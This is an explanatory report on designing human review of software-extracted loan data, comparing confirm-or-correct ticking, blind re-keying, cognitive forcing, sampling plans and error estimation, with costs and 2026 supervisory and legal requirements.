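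In a study described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*, researchers randomly assigned clinicians in a large hospital system to one of three groups. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. Another had to retype the patient's initials, gender and age before the screen would open. The third had no extra step. Both steps significantly reduced wrong-patient orders.

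*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) puts the reduction in Adelman's trial at 41% and reports a 35% fall in its own eight-week pilot of retyping. It also cites an earlier study by Green and colleagues that found a 30% short-term reduction.

These steps worked even though the errors were very rare. Clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. A required action can therefore help people catch rare errors, at least when the check is this easy. The clinician already knows which patient the order is for, so she can check the name on the screen without looking anything up.

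Adelman and colleagues counted an error only when clinicians noticed and withdrew the order themselves. Their 41% reduction applies to other errors only if those fell by the same proportion.

Some of the benefit may also have come from what the screen showed rather than from the click or the typing. In the photograph study, which covered more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients, clinicians placed significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's picture, even though they didn't have to do anything extra. The photographs weren't assigned at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

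For a lender, the closest equivalent is a reviewer who has the wrong applicant's documents open. Asking her to confirm or retype the applicant's name at the start of a file could catch that mistake. The hospital results give weaker support for asking her to tick a box beside gross pay, because she doesn't already know that figure and has to find it on the payslip.

### Cognitive forcing

A more general approach is cognitive forcing, adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that people think before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it missed the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

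Some participants saw the AI suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a forcing step, in which they either answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI help. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
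|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. They also reduced how often people followed its wrong suggestion, from 64% of cases to 48%. But people who never saw a suggestion did much better on these questions than either of the other groups. For a lender that wants to catch the software's errors, this supports hiding the value more than adding a step after showing it.

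The overall score hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, they scored about 67% on those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, though chance could explain the gap. If the gap is real, it resembles the problem of false corrections and would matter more with software that is right 99% of the time.

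The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which one a lender should choose. Waiting would be the hardest to justify, because a 30-second delay on each of the 30,000 fields would take 250 hours, and the reviewer might spend that time looking at something else.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to like and trust the designs less when those designs worked better against wrong suggestions. They conclude that forcing helps people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helps others. That was true for the complete answer, which included the best replacement. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at noticing that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Noticing a wrong value is closer to what a loan reviewer does.

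The forcing steps changed the point at which people saw the suggestion, and none asked them to declare that they had checked something. With a tick, the reviewer sees the value from the beginning. The experiment therefore supports attestation only if the required action makes the reviewer form her own view of the document.

### Who answers for a ticked field?

Attestation has uses even if it doesn't make people read more carefully. A bank that must have every field confirmed or corrected, as OCBC must, needs a record that this happened. If a wrong income turns up later, ticks with names and times let the bank find the reviewer who accepted it and check her other files. A single signature also identifies the reviewer, but doesn't show which fields she had dealt with when she signed.

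Ticks also help with fields that a reviewer forgets. If a phone call interrupts her after the twelfth field, the unticked boxes show her where to resume. This benefit is plausible for a reviewer who is trying to check every field, but much smaller for one who ticks the boxes as quickly as possible.

Expecting someone to examine their work can make people more careful, which may be part of why the American death certificate verifiers did unusually well. A tick makes this kind of examination possible because it records who made each decision, but it gives reviewers little reason to be careful if nobody compares the ticked values with the documents.

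Blind re-keying of a random sample would provide that comparison, and the lender should tell its reviewers that it does this. If 165 wrong values remain among the 30,000 ticked fields, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 17 of them, too few to compare individual reviewers fairly. Without such a sample, a manager or an auditor could easily assume that reviewers had checked every field they ticked, and blame the reviewer for any error, even if the screen had made it hard to see.

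Strict requirements can also make the record less accurate. Some hospitals tried to prevent wrong-patient orders by letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that studies, including a randomised trial, found no reduction in errors, and that clinicians described risky ways around the limit, such as using a colleague's login. A loan reviewer might also use a colleague's login if a button stays locked because an image won't load, and the attestation would then carry the wrong person's name.

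## How can the protocols be combined, and at what cost?

A lender can have staff re-key the few fields where an error would do the most harm and confirm or correct the rest. This combination takes about half as long as re-keying everything.

### Choosing which fields to re-key

A mixed design assigns each field to one of the checks below and adds a sample to find out how well the checks work.

| Fields | What the checker sees | What happens next |
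|---|---|---|
| Critical fields, such as gross monthly pay | The whole document and an empty box | A program compares the entries and sends differences to an adjudicator |
| Other fields with a low confidence score | The whole document and an empty box | The same |
| All remaining fields | The document and a filled box | The reviewer accepts or changes the value |
| A random sample of accepted fields | A second person sees the whole document and an empty box | A program compares her entry with the accepted value |

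The lender chooses the critical fields in advance, picking those that could change its decision. Which fields these are depends on how the lender uses them, as Lonkar points out. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Similarly, the pay date on a slip matters only if the lender uses it to decide whether the slip is recent enough to count.

The typist should also fill in the critical boxes before the prefilled ones appear. If the form already shows net pay and deductions, she can add them up to get the software's figure for gross pay without finding gross pay on the slip.

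Leaving flagged boxes empty, like marking them with coloured flags, may make a reviewer less careful with the rest. A lender could reduce this effect by also emptying some randomly chosen boxes with high scores. It could then use the reviewer's entries in those boxes to estimate how many errors go unflagged. To estimate how many errors the reviewer misses, the lender needs the sample in the last row of the table, drawn after the reviewer finishes.

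The same approach suits payments because they have few critical fields. A second officer could retype the amount and currency from the original instruction instead of approving what is on the screen. At Citigroup, typing $280 into an empty box would have exposed the $81 trillion entry. Retyping would not have stopped the Revlon payment, because the reviewers shared the same error.

### What the combinations cost

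Suppose that 6 of the 30 fields in each hypothetical loan file are critical, and assume that a person needs 8 seconds to re-key a field and 3 seconds to confirm one. For 1,000 files, re-keying the 6,000 critical fields takes 13.3 hours, while confirming them takes 5. Re-keying therefore adds about 8 hours, not counting adjudication.

The critical fields contain 60 of the software's 300 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 30. Re-keying leaves about 8, assuming as before that the typist repeats 10% of the software's errors and mistypes 0.5% of the other fields, and that the adjudicator gets 2% of differences wrong.

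The next table adds flags like those in the earlier example, where 1,500 flagged fields contain 210 of the errors. It is based on the assumptions that flags are spread evenly between critical and other fields, and that reviewers catch half the errors in the fields they check by confirm-or-correct review.

| Design | Hours before adjudication | Fields to adjudicate | Wrong values left | Of these, in critical fields |
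|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 25 | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Re-key critical fields, confirm the rest | 33 | 84 | 128 | 8 |
| Re-key flagged fields, confirm the rest | 27 | 195 | 70 | 14 |
| Re-key critical and flagged fields, confirm the rest | 35 | 240 | 64 | 8 |
| Re-key everything | 67 | 418 | 38 | 8 |

Re-keying the flagged fields removes the most errors per hour, because so many of the errors are in those fields. But it leaves 14 wrong values in the critical fields, most of them unflagged. Re-keying both the flagged and the critical fields takes 10 hours more than confirming everything and removes more than half of the remaining errors.

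The flagged rows depend on two optimistic assumptions. One is that reviewers check the filled boxes as well as before. If they catch only 20% of the errors in those boxes, re-keying the flagged fields leaves about 97 wrong values, and re-keying both groups leaves about 85.

The other is that the typist repeats only 10% of the software's errors in flagged fields. Many of these fields may be smudged or ambiguous, and so hard for her to read too. In the earlier example, a reviewer who saw both the flag and the value caught 80% of the flagged errors and missed 42. Re-keying misses fewer only if the typist repeats less than about 18% of the errors. When the scan itself is the problem, asking the applicant for a better one may be more useful than either check.

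A lender can work out how much an error in a critical field must cost before re-keying saves money. Suppose staff time costs 30 an hour and an adjudication takes 30 seconds. Re-keying the 6,000 fields and settling the differences then costs about 270 more than confirming them and prevents about 22 errors, so each error prevented costs roughly 12. In the confidence-score example, a wrong phone number cost the lender 10 and a wrong income 1,000, so re-keying is well worthwhile for income but not quite for the phone number.

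The assumption that a confirmation takes three seconds may be the weakest. To confirm a value properly, the reviewer has to find it on the slip, which is also the first step in re-keying it. If a proper confirmation takes six seconds, re-keying the critical fields adds only 3.3 hours. Part of the apparent time saving from confirming may therefore come from reviewers not looking at the slip.

Researchers on both sides of the argument about double entry have cited a 1992 study of manual typing in the CAST trial, Reynolds-Haertle and McBride's *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST*. According to a reader's note in an online bibliography, the study found that double entry cut the error rate from 0.17% to 0.05%, took 37% more time and was worth it. The proportional fall is large, but with rates this low it may come from a small number of errors. The extra 37% doesn't apply to a lender, because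 the lender's software does the first entry.

A lender can measure its own rates before it commits to a design. Lonkar recommends starting new software in shadow mode, where it produces values that don't affect any decision. If staff keep typing every field, the lender gets two independent readings of each without paying for extra typing. It can then count the differences and have someone check a sample of the matches to estimate how often staff and software make the same error.

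### Using the applicant's own entry

Applicants often type their income into the application form, which gives the lender another reading without taking any staff time. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that uses applicants' entries in this way when refunding part of the cost of energy-saving home improvements.

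The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extracts details such as the invoice total and the buyer's name from the documents. Software then compares them with the applicant's entries and labels each item "No Verification Needed" if they match or "Manual Check" if they differ.

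This resembles blind re-keying, with the applicant as the typist. The model reads the documents without relying on the applicant's figures, and a reviewer concentrates on where the two differ. The main change is that the applicant has an interest in the result. If she overstates an amount, it won't match the invoice and the reviewer will look at it, unless she has also altered the invoice to match.

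In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 items, Marques and colleagues found that reviewers could skip about 76% of the items. That share includes some items where the system made an obvious error, such as a misplaced digit. They say the system rarely overlooked a real discrepancy. But when they chose a model, they gave priority to avoiding false alarms, because these add to reviewers' work. A lender would probably worry more about overlooked discrepancies.

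After the system went into use, reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%, much less than one might expect from the 76%. They still had other manual work to do, and about 10% of the documents were in file formats that the system couldn't read. Some reviewers also lost confidence in it after seeing errors, even though most of these were minor or false alarms.

The share of applicants who appealed against a decision fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes, but they compared appeals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Appeals are also a one-sided measure, because applicants have little reason to complain about an error in their favour. A lender that relied on complaints would hear about understated incomes more often than overstated ones.

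The comparison works less well when the form requests a different figure from the one the software extracts. An applicant may correctly enter her usual monthly income while the software correctly extracts her July pay, including overtime. The lender would have to word the question on the form to match the extracted field, or its adjudicators would spend their time on harmless differences. Even then, a bank such as OCBC must have an analyst confirm or correct every field, so it couldn't skip the ones that match.

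### Checking a sample in place of everything

The lender may not need to check every field where an occasional error does little harm. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes that clinical trial staff type the data once and then verify only a sample, using a factory-inspection method called a continuous sampling plan.

In the standard version of such a plan, staff check every field until a set number in a row, say 100, are correct. They then check only a random share, say one field in ten, until they find an error, at which point they go back to checking every field. Checking therefore increases automatically when quality falls.

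Write p for the software's error rate, n for the required run of right values and t for the share that staff check while sampling. If errors fall independently, the average lengths of the two phases, counted in fields, are

full checking: u = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ [p(1 − p)ⁿ]

sampling: v = 1 ÷ (tp)

share of all fields checked = (u + tv) ÷ (u + v)

If staff find and correct every error in the fields they check, the residual error rate is p multiplied by the share of fields they don't check. With a run of 100 and a sample of one in ten:

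| Software's error rate | Share of fields checked | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The residual rate is highest when the software gets about 2% of fields wrong, and on average it never goes much above 1.1%, however bad the software becomes. This limit makes the method attractive to a trial office, which can choose the run and the sampling share to meet a quality target. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* gives examples. The office can also calculate both the cost of the check and the gain in quality. According to the paper's abstract, there was no agreed way to do this for double entry.

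At an error rate of 1%, though, the plan would leave about 230 of the 300 errors in the loan files. That may be acceptable for a secondary phone number, but not for income. The ceiling also depends on the checker finding every error. Someone who only confirms prefilled values will miss some, and each missed error extends the run of values that appear correct, so she returns to light sampling too soon. Blind re-keying is therefore the better check for a sampling plan.

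Another option is to accept or reject whole batches, as the American death certificate office did. *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling*, by Van den Bor, Oosterman and colleagues, proposes a way to choose the sample size and the largest acceptable number of errors when trial monitors compare a database with the original records. A computer goes through all the possible combinations of the two, so they don't have to be taken from published standards. For a lender, a batch could be all the pay slips from one employer or one software version, since errors are likely to cluster there.

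### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A lender can estimate how many errors its reviewers missed by having two people check the same data independently, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

*Right or Wrong?* (2016) sets out the first method with two statisticians who look for wrong numbers in the same material. Each tries to find as many as possible in a fixed time, and nobody corrects anything until both have finished. Otherwise the second person couldn't find the errors that the first had already removed. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of errors each person finds and n₁₂ the number that both find. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

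estimated total errors = n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂

Suppose one reviewer finds 150 errors in the loan files, another finds 120, and 60 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 60 of the second's 120, which suggests that she catches half of all errors. If so, her 150 are half of a total of 300. Together the two found 210 different errors (150 + 120 − 60), so about 90 remain.

The estimate is too low when both people overlook the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 300 errors are year-to-date totals in the gross pay box, and neither reviewer notices any of them. They still find 150 and 120 errors, all among the other 200, so about 90 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 200. Since the two found 180 different errors, the lender would conclude that only 20 remain, when 120 do.

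With few errors the estimate is also unstable, and when the lists have none in common it can't be calculated at all. A common adjustment adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

adjusted estimate = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (n₁₂ + 1) − 1

This helps with small numbers but does nothing about errors that both people miss.

A typist can serve as the second checker, since she exposes an error whenever her entry differs from the software's wrong value. In the critical fields she would expose 54 of the 60 errors. If a reviewer working separately caught 30 of the 60, and was equally likely to catch an error whether or not the typist had exposed it, 27 would be on both lists and the formula would give the correct total of 60. But the reviewer probably also misses the 6 errors that the typist repeats. In that case, all 30 of the reviewer's errors are among the typist's 54, and the formula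 gives 54, omitting the 6 that both missed.

With planted errors, the lender knows the right answers in advance:

estimated total of real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors and 150 real ones, the estimated total is 300 real errors, with about 150 still uncaught. With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%, which puts the total between 250 and 375.

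A larger danger is that the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. If the lender plants only misread digits and reviewers catch 75 of the 100, the lender will estimate from the same 150 real errors found that there were 200 in total, and will think that 50 remain instead of 150. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the software has made, including ones that people found hard to spot. Even these leave out any kind of error that nobody has noticed. Planting may also make reviewers more alert than usual, which would again lead the lender to underestimate the remaining errors.

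To find errors that ordinary checkers share, someone has to read a sample differently, for example with the whole loan file, the lender's written definition of each field and enough time to ask the employer about unclear entries. This is too slow for 30,000 fields but possible for a few hundred.

Agreement between reviewers and software is not evidence that either is right. In another Portuguese programme, Marques and colleagues compared summaries written by the model with those that reviewers approved. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the similarity was 0.77 for 50 older applications reviewed without the model and 0.99 for 11 newer ones reviewed with it. The researchers see the increase as a sign that the tool helps to standardise reviews, but the same increase could appear if reviewers had simply kept the model's text.

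### What to log

Lonkar proposes sorting every review decision into four outcomes. Without a later check, a lender's records can't distinguish them all.

| Outcome | What the log shows at the time | What the lender needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer corrects a machine error | A changed value | A check that the new value is right |
| The reviewer accepts a machine error | An accepted value | Re-keying of a sample of accepted fields |
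| The reviewer changes a right value | A changed value | A check that the old value was wrong |
| The reviewer passes on an unclear case | An escalation | The adjudicator's decision |

George Minton's census work suggests adding a fifth, in which the reviewer replaces one wrong value with another. The lender would otherwise count this as a successful correction.

For each field, the log should hold the software's original value, the reviewer's action and its time, a reason code, and any later correction. Lonkar would also record the versions of the model, its written instructions, the image processing and the rules for sending fields to review. A change in any of these can change the errors, so recording only the model's version is not enough. For re-keyed fields, the lender also needs the typist's first entry, the adjudicator's choice and a record of whether the software's value was hidden.

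The lender can then use a checked sample to calculate how often reviewers accept machine errors and how often they change correct values to wrong ones. It should check changed fields as well as accepted ones, because a sample of accepted fields contains no false corrections. Suppose that reviewers change 180 values in the loan files and someone checks all of them. If 150 were wrong before the change and 30 were correct, reviewers falsely corrected 30 of the 29,700 values the machine got right, or 0.1%. Lonkar would also report how often reviewers agree with one another and how many cases stay unresolved.

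### What supervisors and the law require

American bank supervisors don't prescribe either protocol. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers how banks should test statistical models, compare their output with real outcomes and monitor them over time, but not how a person should check extracted values. It excludes generative AI, and therefore the vision-language models that now read many pay slips, although the agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls for these through their own risk management. The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

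The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

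Under this framework, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system produces. An approval that is little more than a click won't necessarily count as meaningful oversight. A reviewer who has three seconds per field may lack the capacity, and one who sees only a tight snippet may lack the information. The amount of human involvement should also depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are, which fits a design in which reviewers spend more time on income than on phone numbers.

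Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place AI-assisted underwriting, the assessment of a borrower's risk, in the second-highest of four risk tiers and real-time credit decisions in the highest. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* includes keeping records that let a bank reconstruct significant AI actions among the practices to consider. A log of the software's value, the reviewer's entry and the final choice would help a bank do this.

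Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and an amendment postponed the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027. The Act exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Software that only copies figures from a pay slip may therefore fall outside Article 14, but a system that also scores the applicant would not.
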